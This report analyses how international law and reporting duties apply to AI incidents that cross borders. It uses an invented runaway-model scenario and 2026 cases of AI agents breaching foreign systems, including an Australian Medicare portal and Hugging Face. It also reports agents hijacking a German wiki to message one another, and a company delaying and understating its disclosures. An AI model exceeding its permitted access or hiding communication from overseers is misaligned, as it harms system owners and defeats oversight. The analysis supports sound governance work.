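# Non-interference norms and the response to AI incidents that cross borders

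## What would other states need when an AI incident starts abroad?

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system causes serious harm or comes close to it. Definitions differ on whether to include these near misses. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares the main ones. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries whose terms many governments borrow, counts only harm that has happened. The EU AI Act largely does the same, while other definitions include near misses. Near misses matter across borders because a government wants to hear of a danger before it arrives.

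An incident crosses a border when the developer, the computers running the system and the people it hurts are in different countries. The origin state is the one from whose territory or companies the incident starts. An affected state is one whose people, systems or territory the incident harms or threatens. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues) notes that systems from one country are often used in others, and that harm may fall in a country that had no part in building them. Of the AI models from 2024 that the research organisation Epoch AI lists as notable, 64.5% came from the United States and 24.2% from China. If serious incidents come mainly from models of this kind, those that most governments face will start abroad. Ordinary software has already caused a similar incident. The forum post *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*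 gives the example of a flawed update from the security company CrowdStrike, which grounded flights and disrupted hospitals in many countries in July 2024.

### Who knows first

Other states would need early evidence of the incident, which is usually held by a private company. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) applied a set of criteria for international escalation to ten documented incidents and asked what evidence was available at each point. They concluded that, for most types of incident, almost no one but developers can see the danger early, and developers have the least institutional incentive to report it. Ten hand-picked cases can't show how common this problem is, but it is easy to see how it arises. A developer may see that someone has copied its model, or that the model has helped a user with a weapon, without knowing whether anyone has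 been harmed, while a hospital whose screens go dark doesn't know that a model is the cause.

The company also holds most of the records that would join the two halves. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026), a study of court disputes, lists what developers hold and their opponents lack: the model, the design documents, the infrastructure and the logs, which are the main source of information on how a system behaves in use. The developer's own government may be no better informed than a foreign one. If a company uses a system only internally, regulators cannot independently find out that it exists or what it can do, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026). Companies can also be slow to report incidents. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI had recorded by 12 August 2026 that one of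 its agents (a model that carries out tasks by itself with software tools) had breached an Australian Medicare portal, but it did not email the responsible agency until 10 September.

There are exceptions. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. Some signs of trouble reach cloud providers or customers but never the developer. Gomez and Machado add in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that intelligence services and journalists uncovered some state-run influence campaigns that had left no trace in any developer's systems.

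### An invented case

Suppose a developer in State A has built a capable AI model. A copy is running without authorisation on rented servers in State B and disrupting hospitals in State C. State C is the affected state. A and B are both origin states, A because the developer is there and B because the servers are. Each controls something that C needs.

| Hour | What happens | Who knows what |
|---|---|---|
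| 0 | The copy starts running on the servers in State B. | Nobody knows of it. |
| 4 | Staff at the developer in State A find signs that a copy of the model is running outside the company's control. | The developer suspects a loss of control and knows nothing of any victims. |
| 10 | Hospitals in State C lose access to patient records and test results, and staff go over to paper. | State C knows of an outage and suspects an ordinary fault. |
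| 20 | State C's cyber agency traces hostile traffic to the servers and writes to State B. | State C knows of State B and has no reason to think of State A. |
| 30 | The developer confirms that the model is its own and tells State A's government. | State A knows the cause, and State C has the casualties. |
| 48 | Hospitals in State C begin to turn emergency patients away. | Nobody yet has the whole picture, unless somebody has passed it on. |

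Existing reporting laws allow more time than this. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the EU AI Act gives companies two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, gives them 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A 15-day period starting at hour 4 would end at hour 364. The Californian duty might not have begun by hour 4, since the law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the developer cannot see what is happening in the hospitals. Any report would go to an authority at home rather than to State C.

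Gomez and colleagues propose an earlier trigger. Their framework treats a developer's loss of control over a model as grounds for immediate international escalation, whether or not anyone has confirmed harm. They argue that the time for useful action is short and that no single actor can see both the danger and its results. Under that rule, State C would receive its warning about six hours before the first hospital lost its records.

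### Six steps of a response

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides the handling of a runaway system into detection, verification, response and recovery, with containment as the first part of the response. The scheme comes from ordinary computer security, where one organisation often controls most of what it has to fix. Between states, some of the work is getting information and help across a border. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides from NIST, the American standards institute, separates the continuing exchange of safety knowledge from the formal report that a company files after a particular event. For an incident that crosses borders, it helps to distinguish six steps. They need not come in strict order, and a sensible government would start on the sixth before finishing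 the fourth.

Detection means noticing the harm or danger and connecting it with an AI system. The developer, the cloud company in State B and the hospitals in State C can each check their own systems without a foreign government's permission.

In notification, an origin state or a company tells others that an incident has happened. The developer could notify State C directly, or State A's government could do so. Notification does not require State C's consent, and it requires State A's only if State A's law bars the company from disclosing the incident.

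State C then needs to know which model this is, what it can do, what its traffic looks like, and what has stopped it before. The developer knows most of this, and the cloud company has records of what ran on its machines. Either can refuse to share information unless its own government has the power to compel it, and that government may be able to restrict what information leaves the country.

Verification means checking a state's or company's account against other evidence, and it ranges from requesting an answer to carrying out an inspection. State C can compare the developer's account with the logs of its own hospitals without asking anyone's permission. It needs the cooperation of State B or the cloud company to examine the servers, and it needs State B's consent to send its own officials to the data centre.

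When the state where an incident started offers help, the affected state has to consent, and it too can invoke sovereignty to refuse. Engineers from State A might know best how to get State C's hospitals running again, but State C has to let them into its medical networks, and it may hesitate to give that access to the country the trouble came from.

Containment means stopping the system or cutting it off from its targets. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) says an AI provider may have to revoke access, isolate the machines that run the model, or return to an earlier, safer version. These steps assume that the provider controls the machines, but in the invented case the cloud company controls them. The cloud company could suspend the rental under its own contract, perhaps within minutes, or State B's authorities could order it to. Meanwhile, State C can block the traffic and disconnect its hospitals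 without asking anyone.

State C has to decide whether to reach into State B's servers itself only if those measures fail or come too late. Gruetzemacher, who leaves the geopolitics aside, writes that a system that has entrenched itself around the world will require either coordination or "unilateral violations of other nations' sovereignty". This overstates the difficulty when the system is on one set of servers and the cloud company is willing to help. It seems much more apt if there are copies in thirty countries, because a single refusal could then leave the system running.

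### Three terms and a worry

Sovereignty is a state's exclusive authority to exercise government powers on its own territory, so State B's police may enter a data centre in State B but State C's police may not. Non-intervention is the legal rule against coercing another state in matters it may decide freely. Non-interference is a wider political commitment to stay out of another state's internal affairs, and governments often invoke it against acts that the legal rule permits, such as public criticism or unwelcome questions. Lawyers dispute the exact limits of sovereignty and non-intervention. While these two rules protect a state from others, the duty of due diligence requires it to take reasonable steps to keep its territory from being used to harm them.

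Writers on AI policy also use "sovereignty" more loosely. When Bengio and colleagues say that one drawback of international coordination is that it "constrains national sovereignty", they seem to mean a state's freedom to make its own policy. A government that signs an agreement to report incidents gives up some of that freedom, but it does so by choice, which does not violate its sovereignty in the legal sense.

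An origin state could refuse every request by calling the incident an internal matter. If State C asks for the logs, State A can reply that domestic authorities are investigating a domestic company and that this is an internal matter. If State C asks for the servers to be shut down, State B can reply that what happens in its data centres is an internal matter too. This reply is easy to give, and a state can use it to refuse anything from an inspection to a telephone call. If it always worked, State C could do little beyond guarding its own networks.

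But a state can refuse only if it has been asked. State C asks for nothing between hour 4 and hour 20 because it does not know there is anything to ask about, and State A's government does not know either until hour 30. This lack of knowledge is enough to explain the silence, without any doctrine of sovereignty.

### Rival explanations

A failed response could therefore have several causes besides the norms. Analysts can tell them apart by imagining one obstacle removed and asking whether the step would then have succeeded.

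The obstacle is legal if international law entitles State A or State B to refuse, or forbids State C to act, and if consent would have removed the obstacle. It is political doctrine if the law permits the step but a government still objects to it as interference, or if the affected state expects that objection and never asks. The two are easy to confuse because a foreign ministry may use the same words for both.

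Under domestic secrecy, officials in State A would be ready to help but their own law would stop them, for instance because the evidence was classified or contained trade secrets. Under company discretion, the company decides and no official is involved. This could happen in many places. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found no duty to report serious incidents from general-purpose AI in eight of the twenty, including Canada, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates. The sign of company discretion is that the home government learns of the incident as late as everyone else.

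Rivalry will probably lead states to warn their allies but not their competitors. Chatham House (2026), the London policy institute, describes the United States and China as competing for technological supremacy. A state in such a contest may fear that an honest account of an incident would reveal what its best models can do, or how badly a company guarded them. Its rival may also not believe the account.

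The last candidate explanation, which may account for a good deal, is that nobody has settled in advance who writes to whom, about what, and how fast. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that developers' safety policies concentrate on prevention and neglect the capacity to respond together when prevention fails. Mengesha's explanation is that such preparation benefits everyone a little but is expensive for a few organisations, so too little of it gets done. Reporting laws do not fill the gap, because in all twenty jurisdictions of the *Mapping* study each duty requires a single actor to report on what it controls. In the invented case, the developer would report a stray copy, the cloud company a bad customer and the hospitals an outage, possibly to three different offices in three countries, and no office would be responsible for putting the reports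 together.

Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* describes a case from December 2025, when Grok, a chatbot from the American company xAI, began producing thousands of sexualised images an hour of real people without their consent, some of them minors. Regulators in several countries reacted within days, but each had power only at home. The article attributes the problem to missing infrastructure, saying that channels for a rapid joint response "simply do not exist", apart from special arrangements such as the round-the-clock contact network for cybercrime under the Budapest Convention. But xAI restricted the images in the countries where they were illegal and left them available in others, which suggests that differences between national laws, and the company's own choice, also contributed to the harm. Better channels would have alerted every government sooner,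 but they would not have given a regulator in London any power over what Grok did for users elsewhere.

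## Who was told when AI agents reached systems in other countries in 2026?

In 2026, AI agents from American companies got into computer systems they had no permission to use. Some of the systems were in other countries, and a few belonged to foreign governments. By 26 September OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had warned more than 100 organisations of such activity, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). None of the known incidents is nearly as serious as the invented hospital case, but for several of them the public record includes the dates when the company knew and when it told someone.

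### Australia's Medicare statistics portal

Services Australia administers Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI model researching public spending on medicines reached non-public files in the agency's Medicare statistics portal and wrote its own files to the server. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave this account in New York on 24 September, in *Press conference* (2026), and said there was no evidence so far that the breach had affected any individual. It was the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026).

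OpenAI did not notice the Medicare breach when it happened. In July its agents breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and the company then searched old training and testing records for other victims. Its security team had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August. Nobody in Australia had noticed it either. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later agreed before a parliamentary committee that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email.

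OpenAI sent that email on 10 September, at least 29 days after it learned of the breach and 84 days after the breach itself, to an address where Services Australia receives security tips from the public. An independent researcher who had found a flaw in the portal would probably have written to the same address, so the choice was less careless than it may seem. But the people who read that inbox are employed to fix flaws, and they treated the message as a report of one. According to Information Age, citing emails tabled in parliament, the security team found the message in a daily sweep on the afternoon of 11 September, began checking the flaw after the weekend and confirmed it on 15 September.

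Services Australia told the national cyber security centre that same day. Its minister heard at the end of the week. The prime minister's office heard on the weekend of 19 September, at about the same time as the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the country's AI Safety Institute. OpenAI had offered in its first email to brief the agency and supply evidence, but Services Australia did not contact the company for details until 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on reports in the Guardian. Richard Marles, the acting prime minister, said OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not mention the matter when they met earlier in September.

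Albanese's office heard of the breach on a weekend 93 days after it happened. For up to 55 of those days, nobody is known to have been aware of it. OpenAI then knew for at least 29 days without telling Australia, and the warning took another nine days to pass through the Australian government to Albanese's office. A strict reporting law would have shortened only the time OpenAI took to tell Australia. An earlier warning could not have stopped the agent, which had long since finished its task, but it would have allowed Services Australia to fix a weakness that others might have found and used in the meantime.

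Kwon told the committee that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to those affected. This was reasonable, because a false or garbled alarm also does harm. But waiting did not make OpenAI's account much more accurate. In the email of 10 September, which Information Age quotes, its security team wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials (passwords and similar keys). *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) quotes the company's later public statement, which lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. If the agency relied on the email, it had less reason to change its passwords. On this evidence, Kwon was right when he said the company had learned that it was better to inform people even with partial information.

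OpenAI's review had also found activity on three other Australian sites. *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company told the Victorian Department of Health on 10 September, the New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research on 18 September, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on 24 September, the day Albanese spoke. The institute had the least to fear, since the agents had failed to get past its access controls. By mid-August OpenAI had a picture of the whole incident that no Australian office could have put together for another month, because two of the four bodies belong to the federal government and two to states. The company could have written to the national cyber security centre at the start. By 6 October it had confirmed access to data in at least five Australian government sites.

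### Canberra's response and OpenAI's apology

Albanese spoke to Altman on the day of the press conference and complained about the delay and the use of a public mailbox. He set up a taskforce under his department, referred the incident to a parliamentary committee on AI, and asked for urgent advice on whether anyone had committed an offence that the federal police should investigate. Four days later OpenAI published *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), in which it apologised for the access and for its handling of the response. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the post, OpenAI had meant to give the agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete, and conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. It promised Australian governments and businesses credits from a $1 billion cyber defence fund, and a taskforce of local experts from outside the company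 to propose, before the end of the year, better rules for reporting such cases.

The prime minister's department (PM&C) then examined how both OpenAI and the Australian government had acted. PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* calls both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate, but describes the company's cooperation since then as constructive. Its criticism of the Australian government is more useful to other governments. Australia had well-tested procedures for malicious cyber attacks, but they were not designed to recognise an incident like this one. Officials were unsure whether it was new, so policy and regulatory agencies did not consider it early.

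PM&C recommends that the government consider mandatory, time-bound reporting of AI safety incidents, including misaligned behaviour (actions that a system's users did not intend) and cyber incidents caused by agents. It also recommends encouraging AI companies to set up research, training and safety work in Australia, so that the government has more leverage over them. A government can do far more about a company with staff and buildings on its own territory than about one it can only contact from abroad, and it can act without another state's consent.

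EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that the government accepted all 18 recommendations on 10 November, and that the review contains no reporting rule or start date. The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026), a Reuters story from the same day, describes a firmer plan for compulsory reporting and a regulator. Legislation is due in 2027. OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic both told the parliamentary committee that they would welcome a mandatory regime.

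### The German wiki, Hugging Face and Gemini

OpenAI's agents also took over a dormant German-language wiki in the spring. They used it for two months to pass messages to one another and left about 18,000 posts, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Outside researchers discovered the takeover, rather than OpenAI or a regulator. OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September, and Reuters established that the company's leaders had already known for weeks. OpenAI also sent a report to the European Commission, whose AI Office supervises providers of general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, would not say when the report arrived. The Next Web mentions no warning to the German government. It is not obvious what the government would have done with one, since nobody had stolen anything or has shown any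 measurable harm.

The wiki is a partial exception to the pattern that only the developer can see an incident early, because the posts were on a public site where curious enough outsiders could find them. The Medicare breach, by contrast, left traces only in the agency's and OpenAI's records, and the agency was not looking for them.

OpenAI was more open about the breach at Hugging Face, an American company with French founders. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) says that OpenAI published a technical report, allowed a third party to investigate and reported the breach to the AI Office. The AI Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Unlike in Australia, the regulator already had a form for such reports, a legal basis for asking further questions and staff assigned to read the answers.

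Google's Gemini model hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. According to Fischer and Presta, Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only after the Wall Street Journal asked for comment. The three companies may have heard earlier, since the two months measures only the delay in telling the public. The laboratory's role complicates who should report, because the organisation running a test may notice the trouble before the developer does, and reporting laws mostly apply to the developer.

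| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | Who heard | Delay after the company knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | By 12 August | Services Australia on 10 September, through an inbox for security tips | At least 29 days |
| Victorian Department of Health | June | Mid-August | The department on 10 September | About four weeks |
| New South Wales crime statistics bureau | June | Mid-August | The bureau on 18 September | About five weeks |
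| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | June | Mid-August | The institute on 24 September | Nearly six weeks |
| German-language wiki | Spring | Weeks before 5 September | The public on 5 September; the AI Office on an undisclosed date | Weeks |
| Hugging Face | July | By mid-August | The AI Office, and the public through a technical report | Unclear |
| Gemini and three companies | Unclear | Unclear | The public, after a newspaper asked | Nearly two months |

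OpenAI disclosed six further incidents on 16 September and introduced a new internal process for reporting safety problems, according to Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. A month later it disclosed four more, involving financial, medical and government data. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, the company rated two of them critical and had taken months to discover or disclose them. OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day on having AI models search about 50 petabytes of records for incidents. A smaller developer that couldn't afford such a search might never find its own incidents, in which case a rule on notification would not help.

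Anthropic's agents have also hacked other organisations' websites. Dave Orr, its head of safeguards, told the Australian committee on 6 October that the company had looked for unauthorised contact with Australian government systems and found none. Australia had no independent way to check this.

### Which reporting duties applied?

Article 55(1)(c) of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, those the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Act does not set a deadline in days for these models, but the EU's voluntary Code of Practice does. Companies sign the Code to show how they will comply with the Act, and OpenAI has signed all of it. Signatories have five days to report a cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

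In the United States, no federal law clearly requires companies to report such incidents, according to Fischer and Presta, and most existing reporting duties come from the states. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the beginning of 2027.

| Rule | What the company must report | Deadline | Did it cover the Medicare breach? |
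|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55(1)(c) | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | Doubtful: an unreleased model and no major harm |
| EU Code of Practice | Cybersecurity breaches; serious harm | 5 days; 15 days | Doubtful for the same reasons |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Probably not: nobody was hurt |
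| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | Essentially the same incidents as in California | 72 hours | No: not yet in force, and the same narrow definition |

The American laws set short reporting deadlines but a high threshold for what must be reported. Fischer and Presta conclude that no known breakout has clearly met the definition of a critical safety incident. The new laws in New York and Illinois will therefore change little for cases like these, because they set a deadline of 72 hours rather than 15 days but use the same definition.

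If the Code's five-day deadline had applied and had started on 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by 17 August, more than three weeks before it wrote to Australia. But the report would have gone to Brussels, and Services Australia would still have depended on OpenAI or an official abroad choosing to tell it. Proposals for rules between governments aim to ensure that officials pass such reports on to the countries affected.

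### Does the EU duty reach unreleased models and minor harm?

Lawyers can argue that Article 55 covered none of these incidents. One argument rests on the Act's definition of a serious incident, which must lead to death or serious injury, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. On a plain reading, the Hugging Face breach led to none of these. The Commission has said in guidelines that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but a court would start from the Act because the guidelines, as Fischer and Presta point out, are not binding.

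There is a good case for the Commission's wider reading, since a breach often shows that an agent could do serious harm well before it does any. The case for the narrow reading is that a company facing a fine should be able to find its duty in the law, not in a later commentary on it. The Code of Practice partly resolves this for OpenAI, which agreed to the five-day limit for breaches when it signed. The Code does not obviously help with the German wiki case. The Next Web argues that neither text sets a clear deadline for reporting that a model behaved in ways nobody intended if there was no concrete consequence. The proposal by Gomez and colleagues to escalate any loss of control, harmful or not, would have covered the wiki case.

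The other argument concerns release, because the duties in Article 55 apply once a company has placed a model on the market. OpenAI said that the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an internal research model that it had never released, and the Medicare breach also came from an internal model. Another article of the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. An agent loose on the live internet is plainly acting on the real world, but it is much less clear that this brings it under the Act. The Act uses "testing in real-world conditions" for trials that a company plans, and OpenAI had not planned to enter anyone's servers.

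This matters in practice because a company may run its strongest models internally without the safeguards built into its products, as OpenAI says it did in the Medicare case. On the narrow reading, a developer would have to report an incident with a released chatbot but not the same incident with a more dangerous model in its own laboratory. That would be a strange result for a law about systemic risk, but legislators sometimes leave such gaps, and a regulator cannot close one just because it is inconvenient.

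OpenAI has so far filed reports without any public ruling on whether it had to, and nobody has said which obligation the wiki report fell under. A cautious company might file even if its lawyers thought the duty did not apply, because the Commission gained new powers in August 2026. Under the Act, the Commission can request documents and information from providers, and it can now fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for incomplete answers. Regnier said that incident reports "are not just a tick-box" and that companies must be precise about the measures they plan to take. The investigation into the Hugging Face report may settle some of these questions. If it ends in a fine and OpenAI appeals, the judges will probably have to decide whether Article 55 applies to an unreleased model.

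### Did any government invoke sovereignty?

No government is on record as citing sovereignty or non-interference to withhold information about these incidents. But the Commission refused to give the date of the wiki report, and the Prime Minister of Australia said that any details touching on national security would stay confidential. The tabled messages also show Australian government staff worrying about whether OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready to. These are ordinary motives of secrecy and public relations, which a government could also have about a purely domestic incident.

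The longest known delays in disclosure happened because companies could decide when to speak. OpenAI did not need any government's consent to write to Services Australia on 12 August, and when it did write, Australia did not object to hearing from a foreign company. Sovereignty norms therefore did not delay the email. In the wiki case, the company's leaders knew for weeks before they confirmed it, and in the Gemini case, Google spoke only when a journalist asked. Missing procedures explain the nine-day delay inside the Australian government and probably OpenAI's choice of inbox.

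This is decent evidence that the norms did not block notification here, but it comes from easy cases. The companies were American, and the governments known to have received warnings or reports were those of an ally and a large market where the company wants to sell. Little harm had occurred, so the origin state had almost nothing to lose from an honest account. The table would also leave out any incident that a government had suppressed by calling it an internal matter. An incident at a Chinese developer, or on a classified American system, would be a much harder test of the norms.

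The United States was the origin state in all of these cases, in that the developers are American, but its government barely appears in the accounts of them. In his opening statement in New York, Albanese described a conversation with Altman but mentioned no message from the US government. OpenAI wrote directly to the Australian agencies. American officials may have spoken to Australian ones in private, as close allies do. The only visible federal step was a general White House accord. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and three other companies signed it in late September, committing themselves to several layers of controls and audits. No federal law clearly obliged OpenAI to tell the US government about the Medicare breach, so American officials may have learned of it no earlier than Australian ones did.

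## What do sovereignty and non-intervention forbid?

Article 2(7) of the United Nations Charter denies the UN any authority to intervene in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state", but it does not restrict member states. After an AI incident, State B could cite the clause against a UN body that demanded the logs from its data centre, but not against State C if it made the same demand. The clause also does not limit enforcement measures that the Security Council orders under Chapter VII of the Charter, which deals with threats to peace.

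The range of domestic matters also shrinks as states make promises to one another. In 1923 the Permanent Court of International Justice, which heard disputes between states before the Second World War, held that a state loses some of its discretion over a domestic subject once it takes on international obligations about it. State A is largely free today to decide how to regulate its AI companies, but it would be less free if it signed a treaty on reporting AI incidents.

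### Coercion and free choice

Between states, non-intervention is a rule of customary law, which forms from what states do in the belief that the law requires it. Its broadest wording is in the UN General Assembly's *Declaration on Principles of International Law concerning Friendly Relations* (1970). The declaration condemns armed intervention and "all other forms of interference" against a state, and forbids economic or political measures that coerce a state into giving up the free exercise of its sovereign rights. Although "all other forms of interference" could by itself include a pointed question from a foreign minister, the declaration requires each principle to be read in light of the others, including the duty of states to cooperate in keeping the peace, whatever their political systems.

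The courts have read the rule more narrowly. The leading case is the International Court of Justice's *Military and Paramilitary Activities*, the 1986 judgment in Nicaragua v. United States. The United States had mined Nicaragua's coastal waters and armed the contras, rebels who wanted to overthrow its government. The court held that an unlawful intervention must concern a matter that a state may decide freely, such as its political system or foreign policy, and must use coercion to influence that decision. Training, arming and paying the contras was a clear breach, because the United States meant to force Nicaragua to change its policies.

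Nicaragua also complained about economic pressure. The United States had stopped its aid, cut the quota for Nicaraguan sugar by 90 per cent and, in 1985, imposed a trade embargo. Nicaragua's lawyers admitted that some of these measures were lawful individually, but argued that together they amounted to intervention. The court disagreed in one sentence and did not explain when economic pressure becomes coercion. Its finding covers only the kind of measures Nicaragua complained of, so a harsher one might still break the rule. But if a full embargo by a much larger country did not break it, a threat of tariffs is unlikely to. The embargo did breach a treaty of friendship and commerce the two countries had signed in 1956, so a state that uses economic pressure also has to check its trade agreements.

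An unwelcome request for logs is not an intervention, because the state that receives it can still refuse. Publishing evidence may embarrass State A, but its government can still decide what to do next. Even theft may not count as intervention. Kurosaki (2026) argues in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* that non-intervention would hardly cover a foreign state's theft of an AI model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), because the theft takes away an asset without forcing the victim's government to change any decision. The same would be true if State C secretly copied the logs from a server in State B, so State B would have to base its complaint on sovereignty.

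Territorial sovereignty is a separate rule, and a state can break it without coercing anyone. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice gave unauthorised flights over a country's territory as an example. If State C's officials walked into a data centre in State B without permission, they would violate State B's sovereignty even if they only looked at the machines.

The court also decided that strictly humanitarian aid is not unlawful intervention, as long as it is limited to relieving suffering and protecting life and health, and is given to everyone in need without discrimination. If State A offered engineers to restart hospitals in State C, the offer would easily pass this test, though State C could still refuse it.

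### The duty to warn

In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and 45 sailors died. The International Court of Justice's *Judgment of 9 April 1949* (1949) held Albania responsible because it must have known about the mines and had warned nobody, although the court never found out who had laid them. The court based the duty to warn partly on elementary considerations of humanity. It also relied on every state's obligation not to knowingly let its territory be used for acts against the rights of other states, from which the principle of due diligence developed.

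The duty depends on what the state knows and how much time it has. The court reasoned that if the mines had been laid only the night before, Albania might have been unable to notify all shipping. But a lookout reported the British ships at about 13:00, and the first explosion came at about 14:53, so the coastal authorities had nearly two hours to warn the ships.

In the invented case, State B cannot plead ignorance after hour 20, when State C's cyber agency wrote to it about the servers and asked for help. State A's government learns the cause at hour 30, 18 hours before the hospitals begin to turn emergency patients away. Its duty to warn is less certain, because the copy is running on State B's servers, whereas Albania's mines were in its own waters. State C could argue that the danger comes from a company in State A, and that humanity requires a warning wherever the machines are. No court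 has decided a case like this.

Before hour 30, State C has little legal recourse against State A. The developer has known since hour 4, but the duty in the Corfu Channel case falls on governments, and a company's knowledge is not automatically its government's. The court refused to presume that Albania knew of the mines merely because it controlled the waters, and looked at the circumstances instead. The nearest mine was 500 metres from the shore, and laying the minefield would have taken at least two hours. When the court's experts sent an unlit motor ship past on a moonless night, observers at a coastal lookout saw and heard it. Few governments watch their data centres as closely as Albania watched that strait, so proving that one of them must have known about a runaway model would be much harder.

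The judgment does help a state that suspects another. When an unlawful act has occurred on a state's territory, others may call on that state for an explanation. It cannot simply reply that it knows nothing, and may have to describe, up to a point, what inquiries it has made. The court also allowed victims to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, because the state in control of the territory often holds the direct evidence. A bare denial from State B would therefore not be an adequate answer to the letter of hour 20, though State C could not insist on seeing every file.

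Britain lost the other half of the case. Three weeks after the explosions, its navy swept the channel for mines against Albania's clearly expressed wishes, saying it needed to secure the evidence before anyone could remove it. According to the International Court of Justice's *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949), a summary of the judgment, the court rejected this defence and held unanimously that the sweep had violated Albanian sovereignty. It treated Albania's failure to carry out its own duties as a mitigating circumstance, and Albania received no remedy beyond the court's declaration of the violation. State C's reason for seizing the servers would be much the same as Britain's for sweeping the channel, so the seizure would probably be illegal too, even if State B had behaved badly.

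### From smelters to AI models

A dispute over air pollution extended these duties to harm from private industry. Fumes from a smelter at Trail, in Canada, had damaged land in the United States. UNEP, the UN's environment programme, reproduces the arbitrators' 1941 conclusion that no state may use its territory, or permit its use, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state, if the injury is serious and shown by clear and convincing evidence. Canada was responsible even though a company ran the smelter. This helps State C, because companies also built the model and own the servers. The standard of evidence is a problem for State C, however, because the developer and the cloud company hold the proof that the model caused the harm.

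The International Law Commission (2001), a body of lawyers that drafts rules of international law for the General Assembly, set out the duties in more detail in its articles on preventing transboundary harm from hazardous activities. The articles apply to lawful activities that carry a risk of significant harm to people, property or the environment in another state. The risk may be a high probability of significant harm or a low probability of disaster. The origin state must take all appropriate measures to prevent the harm, and must prepare contingency plans for emergencies. In an emergency, Article 17 requires it to notify the states likely to be affected "without delay and by the most expeditious means", and to give them all relevant and available information.

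The articles are not a treaty, so they bind states only where they restate customary law. Pemmaraju (2023), who was the commission's special rapporteur on the subject, records in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* only that the General Assembly took note of them. The United Nations' *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities* page lists no treaty based on them. The case for treating the emergency duty as custom is fairly good, because treaties on rivers, oil spills and nuclear accidents contain similar duties. A sceptic could reply that states keep writing the duty into treaties on individual hazards because they don't think a general duty exists.

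The International Law Commission's commentary on the articles gives two historical examples relevant to a government with no law on AI incidents. After a fire at the chemical company Sandoz polluted the Rhine in 1986, Switzerland accepted that it had failed to regulate its industry with due diligence. In the earlier Alabama case, Britain argued that it owed the United States only the care that governments ordinarily take in their domestic affairs. The arbitrators objected, partly because this overlooked Britain's duty to amend its laws if they were insufficient. By the same reasoning, State A could not excuse a late warning by saying that its companies have no duty to report to it. But due diligence is a duty to make reasonable efforts, and it is unclear whether it now requires compulsory reporting of AI incidents.

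### Does an AI incident have physical consequences?

The articles cover only harm that activities cause "through their physical consequences" (Article 1). The commission wanted to exclude harm from monetary, social and economic policies because including it would have made the subject unmanageable. Its commentary requires that the activity have a physical quality and that the harm follow from that quality by the laws of nature, not from a later policy decision. In the commission's example, the articles cover the risk that a stockpile of weapons explodes by accident, but not the risk that its owner goes to war.

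State C would argue that the copy in the invented case resembles the accidental explosion. Nobody decided to attack the hospitals, but signals from physical servers changed the state of other machines, and patients suffered as a result. State C would also argue that the incident is unlike a monetary policy, so the commission's reason for setting the limit does not apply.

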